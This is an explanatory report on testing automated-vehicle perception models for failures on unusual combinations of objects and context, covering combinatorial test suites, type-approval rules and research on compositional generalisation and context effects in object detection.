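# Testing automated-vehicle perception on unusual combinations, and the use of such tests in type approval

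## Object recognition in automated vehicles and what counts as a combination

An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task within limits the manufacturer sets in advance. To steer and brake, it relies on a perception model, which is trained on recorded examples to turn data from cameras, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of nearby objects. No set of recordings contains every arrangement of people, vehicles, light and road that a car will encounter, so a model that works well with pedestrians, bicycles and dark roads separately may still fail when all three appear in one scene.

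Engineers look for such failures by testing combinations of scene properties. The method comes from software testing, where some bugs appear only under certain combinations of settings. It could have a legal use now that the European Union and the United Nations have rules for approving automated vehicles.

### From a camera frame to the brakes

*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) divides a typical automated driving system into modules for sensing, perception, planning and control. The perception module receives a camera frame as a grid of colour values. A neural network first detects regions of the grid that probably contain an object, usually marking each with a rectangle and a confidence score, and the software discards regions that score below a threshold. Classification then gives each remaining region a label from a fixed list, such as pedestrian,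 cyclist or car. Many networks detect and classify in one pass. The system often fuses the result with radar and lidar data, so that a clear laser return can make up for a poor image.

Because a single frame contains no motion, tracking matches each object to the objects in earlier frames and calculates its speed and direction from the change in position. Prediction uses that history and the layout of the scene to forecast where the object will be over the next several seconds. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) calls tracking essential to prediction because an object's past states show its speed and its place in the lane. Planning software then picks a path and a speed that avoid the forecast positions, and the control module turns the plan into steering and braking commands.

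The boundary between perception and planning is partly a matter of convention. Tang and colleagues put prediction inside the planning module, while *To New Beginnings* (2025), a survey of perception software, counts detection, tracking and prediction together as perception. For testing, the important point is the output that perception passes to planning. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, call this output the world model. In most systems it contains a list of objects, which a tester can compare with what was on the road.

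The comparison can reveal several kinds of error. A missed detection, or false negative, is a real object that is missing from the list. A false detection, or false positive, is a listed object that does not exist. A misclassification is a real object with the wrong label. Hoss and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian labelled as a cyclist. They also count errors of state, such as a speed estimate that is too low.

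The planning software won't brake for a pedestrian that the perception system misses, and it may brake unnecessarily for an object that isn't there. Misclassification also matters because motion prediction often depends on the label. Cyclists mostly ride along a lane and pedestrians mostly cross it, so mislabelling one as the other can lead to the wrong forecast. Some trackers also start a new history when the label changes, which discards the motion estimate. According to *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), which proposes a joint model for perception and prediction, existing modular systems have no practical way to stop errors from accumulating across stages while still running in real time.

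Tracking can compensate for some errors. If the model misses a pedestrian in one frame out of thirty, the tracker can estimate the pedestrian's position from their last known course, and little is lost. An error caused by a combination of features in the scene, such as darkness and a bicycle, is harder to compensate for because those features are still there in the following frames. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 14 metres for each second the error lasts.

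Some developers instead train a single end-to-end model to go from sensor data to a planned path, or straight to control commands. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) credits such designs with recent progress but finds that interpretability and verifiability remain significant problems. If a system produces no object list, a tester cannot directly check whether it detected a pedestrian and has to infer this from how the car drives. Hybrid designs that keep intermediate outputs are easier to examine.

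### Attributes, combinations and context

An attribute is a property of a scene that can take several values. Lighting is an attribute, with values such as daylight, dusk, street lamps and unlit night. Object type and the object's position on the road are also attributes. A combination is particular values of two or more attributes occurring together, and a t-way combination fixes the values of t attributes. For example, "pedestrian, unlit night" is a 2-way combination, or pair.

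The same vocabulary may enter the UN's guidance on automated driving. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal from WMG, an engineering department of the University of Warwick, would replace "parameters" with "attributes and their respective values" in a passage on dependencies, because values depend on each other too. For example, weather and temperature are compatible attributes, but not when their values are snow and 30 °C.

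Context means everything in an image other than the object to be recognised. If that object is a person crossing the road, the context includes the asphalt, the darkness and the absence of painted stripes. A bicycle the person is holding is also context, unless the tester treats the person and bicycle as one object. That choice changes how test coverage is calculated.

### New object, degraded image or new combination

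In 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a dark road, away from any crossing. A perception model could omit a person in that situation from its object list for quite different reasons.

The bicycle might be a new object for the model. If the training images contained no bicycles, the model could not have learned what one looks like, and the lighting and the missing crossing have little to do with the error. The obvious remedy is to add pictures of bicycles to the training images.

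The image might instead be degraded. Fog, blur or water on the lens removes information before the model receives it, and in thick enough fog no model could find the person, even in a familiar scene.

The remaining case is a new combination. The training images contained plenty of bicycles, but nearly all had riders or were parked against walls. Pedestrians were mostly on pavements and crossings, and dark roads mostly had cars on them. The image is good enough and every element in it is familiar, but the training images rarely or never showed these elements together. An error here is a compositional failure if the model handles the same elements correctly in other combinations.

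Sorting real errors this way takes some care, because the example sits close to both borders. Darkness is a lighting value, but it also degrades the image, since a dim scene gives the camera less signal and more noise. And someone could argue that a person bent over a handlebar, with two wheels alongside, has an outline of its own and counts as a new object. A tester can settle much of this by changing one element at a time:

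- the same person and bicycle, away from a crossing, in daylight;
- the same person without the bicycle, on the same dark stretch of road;
- the same person and bicycle in the same darkness, on a marked crossing.

If the model detects the person in all of these cases and fails only on the full combination, neither the outline nor the darkness explains the error by itself. If it also misses the person without the bicycle, the dim image is the more likely cause. A failed test therefore establishes a compositional failure only if the model also passes the neighbouring tests.

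*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles, defines "operational safety" as the absence of unreasonable risk from several sources. Among these sources, it lists functional insufficiencies, such as false or missed detection, separately from disturbances such as fog, rain and shadows. The definition does not list combinations separately, so it groups compositional failures with all other missed detections.

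### How combinations multiply

A compositional test suite is a set of tests chosen to include every combination of attribute values on a stated list. The list is needed because there are too many possible combinations to test them all. Even a coarse description of a street might have ten attributes with four values each, which gives 4^10 = 1,048,576 different scenes. Testing each scene once, at one minute per test, would take about two years.

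There are far fewer combinations of just a few attributes. There are 45 ways to choose two attributes out of ten, and with four values each, 4 × 4 = 16 ways to fill them in, which makes 45 × 16 = 720 pairs. In general, n attributes with v values each have C(n, t) × v^t combinations of size t, where C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t attributes out of n.

| Attributes fixed | Ways to choose them | Value patterns for each choice | Combinations |
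|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | 16 | 720 |
| 3 | 120 | 64 | 7,680 |
| 4 | 210 | 256 | 53,760 |
| 10 (full scene) | 1 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

An eleventh attribute would quadruple the number of full scenes to 4,194,304 but raise the number of pairs only to 880. Each scene contains 45 pairs, so a well-chosen table of tests (a covering array) can include all 720 pairs in far fewer than 720 scenes. These figures assume that every combination can occur. Exclusions, such as snow with summer heat, lower them somewhat.

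The bicycle example shows that the size of a combination depends on how the tester defines the attributes. If object type (pedestrian), what the person is pushing (a bicycle), lighting (unlit) and position (away from a crossing) are separate attributes, the scene is a 4-way combination, one of 53,760, and a suite that contains every 3-way combination might not include it. If "pedestrian pushing a bicycle" is a single value of object type, the same scene is a 3-way combination, and that suite would have to include it.

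Each value also covers a range of cases. "Unlit night" includes full moon and heavy cloud, and "pedestrian" includes a child in a yellow raincoat and an adult in black. One test per combination samples only one of these cases, and the count of combinations does not reflect the rest.

### The terms of approval

The operational design domain (ODD) of an ADS is the set of conditions its manufacturer designed it for. According to the European Commission, these include environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. A shuttle that runs only by day on a closed site has no dark roads in its ODD, so its test suite can leave them out.

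A triggering condition is something in the scene that leads a system with no fault to behave hazardously. Hoss and colleagues describe the idea from an early version of the standard ISO 21448, which used the phrase "triggering events" for conditions such as poor weather and poor-quality reflections. Such an event causes an error only if the perception software has a matching weakness, and the same can be true of an unusual combination. The European Commission's regulation uses "failure" only for the result of a fault, meaning an abnormal condition in hardware or software, so a compositional failure in which every component works as built is not a "failure" under the regulation.

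A safety case is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that a system is acceptably safe. For example, under the version of UL 4600 (a voluntary industry standard) that Hoss and colleagues reviewed, a manufacturer that claims acceptable perception performance must support the claim with at least the false-negative and false-positive rates. Overall rates are weak evidence about rare combinations. If one pedestrian in 10,000 in a test set is pushing a bicycle across an unlit road, missing every such pedestrian adds only 0.01 percentage points to a model's overall miss rate.

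In type approval, an authority certifies before sale that a vehicle type meets the rules. In the EU, approval authorities or their technical services assess the automated driving system (ADS) against set specifications, and the manufacturer must also document that the system is free of unreasonable risk. UN Regulation No. 185, which the UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted in June 2026, also provides for approving vehicles with an ADS (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

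The United States has no such step, and NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, approves nothing in advance. Its *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2014) explains that manufacturers certify with "reasonable care" that their own vehicles comply with federal safety standards. NHTSA has run a compliance testing programme since 1968 and can impose civil penalties. The standards must be in objective terms, and none yet sets performance requirements for an automated driving system (ADS) itself. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) dates the start of rulemaking on such requirements to March 2026.

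Under type approval, an official can weigh a manufacturer's test results together with its arguments, but under US self-certification the manufacturer judges its own compliance and so needs a test with a clear pass mark. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US industry association, supported the UN's parallel global technical regulation but objected that its safety-case requirements regulate a manufacturer's internal processes, whereas US standards address vehicle performance. A fixed list of combinations would suit the US demand for objectivity fairly well, but manufacturers could train their models specifically to handle those combinations.

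Under either system, someone has to decide what passing a suite of combinations shows about a vehicle. By itself, a pass shows only that one version of one model found the right objects in one set of images. An authority also needs grounds to think that the model will find the right objects in other images of the same combinations and in combinations that nobody listed, and that the car will then brake in time. The inference to unlisted combinations goes furthest beyond the test results, and it depends on whether a model that has learned the parts will recognise them in arrangements that were not in its training data.

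## When learning the parts is enough to recognise new combinations

Training adjusts a perception model to lower its average error on the training images. Nothing in this process limits the model to evidence from the object itself, so it also learns to use the context where that lowers the error. This usually makes the model more accurate, but it can also make it fail on an unusual combination of object and context.

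### Grass as evidence for a cow

Suppose a model has to tell cows from other animals, and 98% of the cows in its 10,000 training images are standing on grass:

| | On grass | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | 4,900 | 100 |
| Other animal | 1,000 | 4,000 |

A model that ignored the animal and answered "cow" whenever it found grass would be right 8,900 times out of 10,000. A better model combines the background with the animal's shape. If the two clues are independent, it should apply Bayes' rule by multiplying the odds from each. Grass multiplies the odds that the animal is a cow by 4.9 (4,900 to 1,000), and any other background divides them by 40 (100 to 4,000).

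Suppose a blurred cow on grass has a shape that looks a little more like a horse, so the shape alone gives odds of 2 to 1 against a cow. The grass changes the odds to 2.45 to 1 in favour, and the model classifies the image correctly. If a cow on a beach has a clearer outline, its shape might give odds of 10 to 1 in favour of a cow, but the beach changes them to 4 to 1 against, and the model classifies the image as "other animal". Training does little to correct this mistake because only 1% of the images show cows away from grass.

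If the cow were very clear, with odds of 1,000 to 1, the beach background would lower the odds to 25 to 1, still strongly in favour of a cow. So the background does most harm when the object is hard to make out. This is a problem on dark roads, where a person's outline is weak evidence and the model relies more on where people usually are.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses the cow on the beach to illustrate a shortcut, meaning a strategy that solves the training task in an unintended way. Images tend to show cows on grass because cows graze there, not because of a mistake in collecting the data, and even very large datasets contain many such patterns. Researchers can measure the effect in a particular model by moving objects into other pictures, and they use theory to study when a model could avoid it altogether.

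### Filled and empty cells

The combinations of two attributes form a grid, with the values of one attribute down the side and the values of the other along the top. The training images fill some cells and leave others empty, and the model must be right on the empty ones too. Researchers call this ability compositional generalisation. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) describes such a grid by n, the number of values for each attribute, and k, the number of filled cells for each value. With n = 4 and k = 2, the training images fill 8 of the 16 cells.

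The filled cells don't determine what belongs in the empty ones. Suppose a dark coat in dim light has a brightness of 1 in the image, a white coat in dim light 8, and a dark coat in bright light 10. A white coat in bright light would have a brightness of 8 + 10 − 1 = 17 if the effects of coat and light add, but 8 × 10 = 80 if they multiply. Both rules fit the three known cells exactly, so more pictures of those cells can't show which rule is right.

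Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) show in *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* that the problem is general. Unless something restricts how images arise from their elements, two different processes can produce the same images for every combination in the training data and different images for the rest. Any guarantee that a system will recognise new combinations therefore has to assume something about how elements combine.

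### Conditions that guarantee success

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, proved such a guarantee and tested it on pictures of two simple coloured shapes. In their account, an image arises in two steps. Functions φ₁ and φ₂ draw each shape on its own canvas from a description of its position, size, colour and so on. A composition rule C then merges the canvases, for example by laying one over the other, so the image is C(φ₁(z₁), φ₂(z₂)), where z₁ and z₂ are the two descriptions. Apart from some technical requirements, a model that draws images from descriptions will be right on every combination if:

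- every value of each shape's description occurs somewhere in the training images;
- those images vary enough to reveal what each value contributes, so that every part of a shape at the back is visible at least once;
- the model combines its canvases by the same rule C;
- the model reproduces the training images exactly.

The proof works like the coat sum. Once the rule is fixed, the filled cells determine what each element contributes, and those contributions determine the empty cells.

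In the main experiment's training images, one shape stayed in a basic configuration while the other varied, so training included every element but few of the pairings. An ordinary network and one with the composition rule built in both scored an R² of about 0.95 on the kinds of pairing used in training (R² is the share of variation a model explains, and 1 is perfect). Over all pairings, the network with the rule stayed at 0.951, but the ordinary network fell to −0.5, which is worse than always drawing the average image.

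When the training data broke the conditions, the model performed worse where the theory predicts. Leaving out a range of positions caused errors in exactly that range, and always hiding part of the back shape reduced R² to 0.589. However, one version of the model succeeded even though no training set could have met the visibility condition, so the conditions, though sufficient, are not always necessary.

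A perception model works in the opposite direction, from image to description. Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023) proved when autoencoders, which work in both directions, can generalise to new combinations of objects, in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*. An encoder turns the image into a set of slots, one for each object, and a decoder redraws the image from the slots. The proof assumes that each pixel depends on only one object and that the decoder draws each slot separately and adds up the results. Such a decoder draws new combinations correctly, but the encoder may still misread them. The researchers therefore added a training step that mixes slots from two images, draws the mixture and penalises the encoder if it doesn't recover the same slots. In Slot Attention, an existing model of this type, this step and two design changes together raised the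 R² for recovering objects in new combinations from 0.81 to 0.94, compared with 0.99 for familiar ones.

*Toward Compositional Generalization in Object-Oriented World Modeling* (Zhao, Kong and colleagues, 2022) gives a related guarantee for predicting how objects move. Each scene contains K objects from a library of N. The guarantee requires a symmetry in the model: replacing an object and then predicting must give the same result as predicting and then replacing the object. A model with this symmetry applies what it has learned to every selection of K objects, provided each object appeared somewhere in training.

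The researchers trained the models on 100 of the 15,504 possible scenes containing 5 objects from a library of 20. They scored predictions five steps ahead on a scale where 100 means the model always ranks the true outcome first. A model with the full symmetry scored 99.9 on new scenes. Another, which had no reliable way to match actions to objects, scored 100 on its training scenes and 32.2 on new ones. The researchers' own design, which learns the matching and needs less than half the memory of the fully symmetrical model, scored 98.0 on training scenes and 75.1 on new ones. Training scores barely reflected these differences in performance on new scenes.

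### Whether road scenes meet the conditions

**Every value seen.** This is the easiest condition to check, at least for the attributes on a developer's list and within the ODD. For a continuous attribute, the training data must cover the whole range. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained image generators to draw circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels. The generators drew intermediate sizes correctly 96.8% of the time, but sizes outside the range only 51.5% of the time. If detectors behave similarly, a training set with pedestrians only at medium distance does not cover "pedestrian" as the proofs require.

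A known rule of composition is the condition that road scenes meet least well. A parked van hides the legs of the person behind it, a wet road reflects tail lights, and a tree's shadow changes the colour of a coat. The first proof by Wiedemer and colleagues allows one object to cover another if the training images vary enough. The autoencoder proof does not, and the researchers left overlapping objects out of their images. They acknowledge that their assumptions "cannot adequately model general multi-object scenes". The symmetry in the work of Zhao and colleagues fails just as easily on a street, because swapping a bollard for a lorry also hides whatever is behind the lorry.

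In *Interaction Asymmetry*, Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024) extended the theory to objects that affect each other in limited ways, such as a cylinder reflected in a shiny cube. They grade interactions by order. At order zero, each pixel depends on one object. At first order, two objects can affect the same pixel, but their effects add. At second order, one object can change the effect of another. They prove the result up to second order and conjecture that it holds for higher orders.

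A pedestrian in fog at night involves a third-order interaction if the lamp, person and fog are treated as separate elements. The light that reaches the camera from the person's coat is roughly the headlamp's intensity multiplied by the share that the coat reflects and the share that gets through the fog. Taking logarithms would turn this product into a sum, but this no longer works if a street lamp adds a second source of light.

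The autoencoder and interaction proofs also assume that an image contains enough information to recover its underlying description. If a van completely hides a child, the frame contains no information about the child, so no training method can enable a model to detect the child from that frame.

**A suitable architecture.** Detectors usually map an image straight to labels, with no decoder that redraws the scene. Brady and colleagues show why this makes it harder to guarantee that a detector will recognise new combinations. A developer can build the required structure directly into a decoder, but the equivalent constraint on an encoder depends on the geometry of the images it will process, including new combinations that nobody has collected.

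They then trained encoders from scratch on realistic synthetic pictures of animals. All scored nearly 100% on familiar combinations. On unseen pairings of animal and background, the encoders that learned from labels scored below 0.01%, and one that learned without labels reached 7.9%. Accuracy was 53% to 65% for unseen pairings of animal and texture, and 96% or higher for unseen pairings of two animals that never overlapped. The ordinary architecture was therefore good enough when the elements did not interact, but it failed almost completely on new combinations of object and background, such as the cow on the beach or the pedestrian on the unlit road.

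Camposampiero and Barbiero (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, trained more than 5,000 models and concluded that general-purpose vision networks lack the built-in structure they need to recognise new combinations. Their design improved accuracy by 23.43% over the baselines and added 16% more parameters, whereas fully separating the attributes would have added 600%.

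### More images or more combinations

If a developer collected ten times as many photographs of cows in the same way, 98% of the cows would still be on grass. Uselis and colleagues tested the effect of adding images without adding combinations. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on simple pictures labelled with two attributes. Each attribute had three values, and the training images covered only three of the nine possible combinations. Even after they quadrupled the number of training images, accuracy dropped by 60% to 80% on the unseen combinations.

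Training on more of the combinations did help. With less than about 10% of them in training, the network didn't reliably learn to distinguish even the individual values. With 25% to 75%, its internal features contained information about both attributes, and accuracy on unseen combinations reached 60% to 80%. Above 75%, accuracy passed 90% on most of the datasets. These figures are somewhat high because the researchers picked the best version of each network by its results on the test images.

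At the highest coverage, the features had become nearly additive, meaning that the list of numbers representing an image was close to the sum of one list for the first attribute's value and another for the second's. Uselis and colleagues proved that if features are exactly additive and the lists for different values are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough for a classifier to classify all the other combinations correctly. A developer still can't collect only two combinations per value, because in these experiments a network trained from scratch developed such features only when its training data covered most of the grid.

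Uselis, Dittadi and Oh later proved, in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026), that additive features are also necessary if a model is to be right on every combination and give stable answers when retrained on different subsets. The proof assumes standard training, two-valued attributes and a simple final layer. It also shows that the directions for different attributes must be at right angles, so that a change in lighting does not affect how the model classifies the object. In CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, three families of large pretrained vision models, an additive description explained between 0.4 and 0.6 of the variation in the features, and the models closer to additive were more accurate on unseen combinations. Developers could therefore measure how additive a model's features are, although the link with accuracy is a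 correlation and the study did not use road images.

Scale can also help. Brady and colleagues found that the encoders that did so badly when trained from scratch improved greatly when they started from networks pretrained on very large collections, and larger collections helped more. This is compatible with the result on quadrupled data, because Uselis and colleagues added images only to cells that were already filled, whereas a collection from the whole web also fills new cells. Such a collection may also contain some of the combinations that the experiment treats as unseen, in which case part of the improvement is not generalisation.

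Two 2026 studies in neighbouring fields support training on more combinations rather than more examples of each. Sethi and colleagues found that image generators trained on many combinations with few examples of each did better than those trained on few combinations with many examples. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) reports on a family of 64 robot tasks. Training on a quarter of them, chosen so that every pair of values occurred, gave a success rate of 78.2% on new combinations, compared with 78.6% overall after training on all 64. When the training set was small, including each value at least once was not enough for generalising to new combinations.

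The robot result is encouraging because covering pairs takes much less data than covering whole scenes. But robot tasks and generated circles are very different from detecting pedestrians, so it would be unsafe to assume that covering pairs is enough on a road. A safer inference is that another million kilometres of ordinary driving would mostly add images of combinations that are already well covered. Whether it helps depends on which combinations the existing data lack.

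### Why the proofs give no failure rate

The theory can identify circumstances in which a compositional failure is avoidable, and it suggests preventing the failure by collecting examples of more combinations, building the right structure into the detector, or training on recombined scenes. It cannot establish how often a given detector misses a person pushing a bicycle across an unlit road, which is the number an approval authority would most like to have.

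The guarantees from Wiedemer and colleagues hold only for a model that fits its training data perfectly. No real detector does, and the researchers leave to future work how a small training error limits the error on new combinations. A model can also break one of the conditions for the guarantees and still succeed, so a broken condition does not imply any particular failure rate.

The experiments don't give a general rate either. In the basic test by Uselis and colleagues, accuracy on unseen combinations fell by about 78% for recognising digits but only 3% for recognising a shape's orientation, with the same type of network and the same share of the grid filled. Because the results vary so much, an average over attributes would be a poor guide to how well a detector recognises pedestrians at night. An estimate for a particular detector has to come from testing it on images of the relevant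 combinations.

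## Laboratory experiments that place familiar objects in unfamiliar settings

A researcher can test whether a model misses an object because of its surroundings by changing only one element of the image and running the model again. They might add an object, remove one or swap the background. Most of these experiments use COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs with outlines and labels for 80 types of object.

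### An elephant in the living room

In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) tested five object detectors trained on COCO. They cut an object out of one photograph along its outline, pasted it into another, and moved it across the picture in small steps, which gave about a thousand test images for a typical pair of photographs. The detectors had learned all 80 COCO object types in training, so the object was familiar and only its surroundings were new.

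"The Elephant in the Room" opens with an example in which an elephant is pasted into a picture of a living room at different positions. At many positions the detector missed the elephant, and at one it labelled the elephant a chair. Adding the elephant also changed the detector's output for the rest of the room, including for objects the elephant did not touch. The detector no longer reported a cup and a book, and it relabelled a chair as a couch.

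The researchers measured this effect on other objects by comparing the detector's boxes for the original objects in 29 images before and after pasting. A score of 1 means that every box kept its exact position and label, and missing, extra or relabelled boxes lower the score. The table gives the share of positions at which the score fell below a loose threshold (0.5) and a strict one (0.95).

| Positions counted | Score below 0.5 | Score below 0.95 |
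|---|---|---|
| All positions | 20.6% | 53.7% |
| Pasted object covers at most 20% of any original object | 6.7% | 22.6% |
| Pasted object covers no original object | 4.5% | 9.0% |

Most of the serious changes happened where the pasted object hid part of something else, but some happened when it hid nothing. In a small trial with Google's text-reading service, moving a pasted keyboard changed the reading of a distant sign from "dog bi" to "La Cop".

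These numbers are for detectors from 2018 and are now out of date, but the experiment still matters because it started a dispute about what such edits measure.

### Pasted edges, hidden objects or context

An elephant pasted into a photograph of a room has sharp edges and the wrong lighting, unlike anything in the training photographs. If these artefacts cause the detector's error, the experiment shows little about how it handles new combinations. Partial occlusion could also cause the error, because detectors have long struggled with objects that are only partly visible. A third possible cause is context, since elephants and bookshelves rarely appear in the same photograph and the detector may therefore count the room as evidence against an elephant.

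Rosenfeld and colleagues tried to separate these possible causes of error by copying an object to another place in its own photograph, which kept the camera, the light and the mix of object types the same. The errors continued. The foot of a copied cow was labelled a remote control when it was beside a television, and part of a copied plant near someone's hand was labelled a handbag or a cup.

An unfamiliar mix of object types therefore can't be the whole explanation. The copies don't rule out the other two explanations, because a copied object still has cut edges and can hide other objects. The wrong labels are a hint that context plays a part, since a remote control is a sensible guess for a small shape next to a television, and a damaged edge alone would not explain that label. But this test covered only four images and one detector.

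The researchers themselves put most of the blame on what they call feature interference. A detector describes each object with features from a rectangle that also contains background, and some of those features depend on pixels outside the rectangle. They examined a partly visible cat that a detector called YOLOv3 had labelled a zebra:

- with everything outside the cat's rectangle blacked out, the label was still "zebra";
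- with the background inside the rectangle blacked out as well, it became "cat";
- with random noise added outside the rectangle, it became "dog".

So pixels that were not part of the cat affected the label the detector gave it. This adds to the context explanation by showing how context enters the decision, whether it helps or harms. It doesn't explain every case, though. Detectors also discard boxes that overlap a higher-scoring box. If a pasted object hides the higher-scoring box, a discarded one can return and displace other boxes that it overlaps. This chain reaction could change labels some distance away even if context played no role.

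A better control for pasting is to paste the object into a matching scene as well as a clashing one. Both images then have cut edges, but only one has the wrong context. Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *When Pigs Fly*, compared people and models on a set of 2,259 images that includes both kinds. People saw each image for a fifth of a second, and the models received the object's location and only had to name it. For the second-largest of four object sizes, the share of correct answers was:

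| | Ordinary photograph | Pasted into a matching scene | Pasted into a clashing scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 78.9% | 66.0% | 38.8% |
| Faster R-CNN (a standard detector) | 65.1% | 53.2% | 39.0% |
| CRTNet (the researchers' own network) | 91.5% | 87.3% | 51.1% |

Pasting an object into a matching scene lowered Faster R-CNN's score by 12 points, and using a mismatched scene lowered it by another 14. For CRTNet, the drops were 4 and 36 points. Context therefore has a large effect of its own. But pasting also lowers scores, as sceptics argue, so a study of context without a matching-scene control will overstate its effect.

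Bomatter and colleagues also avoided pasting by rendering 15,773 images of simulated apartments, with 36 types of household object. They lifted an object 25 centimetres into the air, put it somewhere unlikely (a microwave in a bathroom), did both, or enlarged it two to four times. In a further set, they replaced everything around the object with plain grey or noise. CRTNet, which had been trained on real photographs, was less accurate with every kind of violation than in normal scenes. For small objects, it was less accurate in each kind of odd scene than with no scene. The artificial look of the rendered images can't account for the difference, because the rendered scenes with normal context look artificial too.

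### Taking an object away

Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, ran the experiment in reverse. They deleted one object from a photograph and had a separate network fill the hole with plausible background. A classifier that recognises a keyboard by its appearance should give "keyboard" a higher score when the keyboard is there and the monitor is gone than when the monitor is there and the keyboard is gone. In symbols, if S is the classifier's score for an object, I is the image and the minus sign stands for deletion, the classifier should satisfy

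S(I − context object) ≥ S(I − the object itself).

Researchers tested a classifier on COCO photographs, deleting the target object from one copy of each image and each context object in turn from others. The score for an object should be lower when that object is deleted than when a context object is deleted. In 34% of cases, at least one context deletion broke this rule. In one image, "keyboard" scored 4.67 with the keyboard deleted and 1.99 with the monitors deleted. The worst result was for computer mice, where the classifier broke the rule more than 90% of the time. Its average precision for mice on ordinary test images was still 0.88 out of 1, because mice in those images nearly always appear with a desk and a screen.

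The result most relevant to driving comes from segmentation, in which a model assigns every pixel to a class such as road or pavement. The usual measure is intersection over union, which is the area shared by the model's region and the true region, divided by the total area the two cover. When the researchers deleted a car, this measure changed noticeably for the road in 21% of images and for the pavement in 22%. In one example the model marked a pavement where there was none. It had apparently learned to tell roads from pavements partly by where the cars were, which is unreliable on an empty street.

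Deletion can also leave artefacts. Shetty and colleagues argue that the artefacts don't explain the result, because deleting an object affected only a few particular classes, whereas flawed filling should affect all of them. This argument is reasonable but incomplete, because the hole left by a car is filled with something like road surface, and a slightly wrong texture there could lead a model to confuse roads and pavements in particular.

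The check on unedited photographs is more convincing. The model scored 0.86 for roads and 0.67 for pavements on 258 images with cars, but only 0.68 and 0.40 on 149 images without cars. Editing cannot explain these drops, although streets without cars may also differ in other ways, such as having no kerb. The edited images, which change only one thing but may contain artefacts, showed a difference in the same direction.

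The researchers then retrained the model on images with objects deleted. Deleting a car now affected roads in 9% of images and pavements in 14%. On real streets without cars the scores rose only to 0.72 and 0.46, so most of the gap remained.

### Familiar cars from unfamiliar angles

Viewing angle is also an attribute. Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, rendered 15,000 street images of five car models from five ranges of angle, giving 25 combinations. They held out some combinations for testing, so a network might train on one car from the front and another from the side, then have to recognise the first car from the side. Each network had to name both the car and the angle.

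They varied how many of the other cells appeared in training but kept the total number of images the same. Networks trained on more cells, and so on fewer images of each, did much better on the held-out cells and somewhat worse on new images of the cells they had trained on. The same happened with photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable and with handwritten digits in different positions and sizes. These results agree with the later grid experiments by Uselis and colleagues, and here the fixed number of images rules out extra data as the cause.

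Madan and colleagues also compared one network that learned both tasks with two networks that each learned one. The shared network did slightly better on familiar combinations, but the separate ones did far better on new ones. Doubling the width of the shared network made almost no difference, so the separate networks' advantage did not come from size.

The researchers attribute this to specialised units inside the network. A unit is useful for recognising a car if it responds more strongly to that car than to others, and equally strongly from every angle. Selectivity is S = (a − b)/(a + b), where a is the unit's average response to its preferred car and b is its average response to the others. Invariance, I, is 1 minus the difference between the unit's strongest and weakest responses to its preferred car across all angles. The overall score is √(S × I), so a unit needs both properties to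 score well. The score rose as training included more combinations, and it was higher in the separate networks. This is a correlation, but it fits the theory that a model has to represent attributes independently to recombine them.

A developer who chose between the shared and the separate networks by their accuracy on familiar combinations would have picked the one that failed more often on new combinations.

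### New objects and new combinations in real road scenes

All of these experiments change images on purpose. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *CODA*, instead searched more than a million recorded road scenes for rare ones and kept 1,500, with 5,937 labelled objects that were in the vehicle's way or about to be. The best detector had an average recall of 12.8% on these objects. (Average recall is the share of objects found, averaged over stricter and stricter demands on how well the box fits.)

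It would be easy to quote this as a failure rate for unusual combinations, but more than 90% of the objects belong to types that driving datasets usually leave out, such as dogs, pushchairs and traffic cones. Li and colleagues report the common types separately, and the two groups give very different results. These are the ranges for six detectors trained on BDD100K, a large American driving dataset:

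| Objects to find | Average recall |
|---|---|
| Objects in BDD100K's own validation images | 40.2–43.5% |
| CODA: common types (pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles) | 24.4–31.0% |
| CODA: other types, mostly new to the detectors | 6.5–9.7% |

So most of the drop comes from new objects. The common types are more relevant to unusual combinations, and recall on them also fell by about a third. Part of that low recall is due to how the objects were selected. For the largest part of the collection, an automatic filter removed objects that another detector had already found, so the remaining pedestrians and cyclists were largely ones that detector had missed.

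The images also do not show why an object was hard to find. A detector might miss a cyclist in CODA because the cyclist is in an unusual place, far away or in an odd posture, or because the camera is unfamiliar. Without the neighbouring tests, nobody can class these misses as compositional failures.

### Detectors and vision-language models in 2026

Two studies from 2026 ran similar tests on newer models, and both found a substantial effect. Neither repeated the 2018 transplant on the same images, so their results can't be compared directly with the older percentages.

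Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, moved single objects from COCO photographs onto natural backgrounds that contained no other detectable object. The number of missed objects rose steeply for all five detectors:

| Detector | Increase in missed objects |
|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 227% |
| RF-DETR | 184% |
| YOLO26 | 159% |
| D-FINE | 152% |
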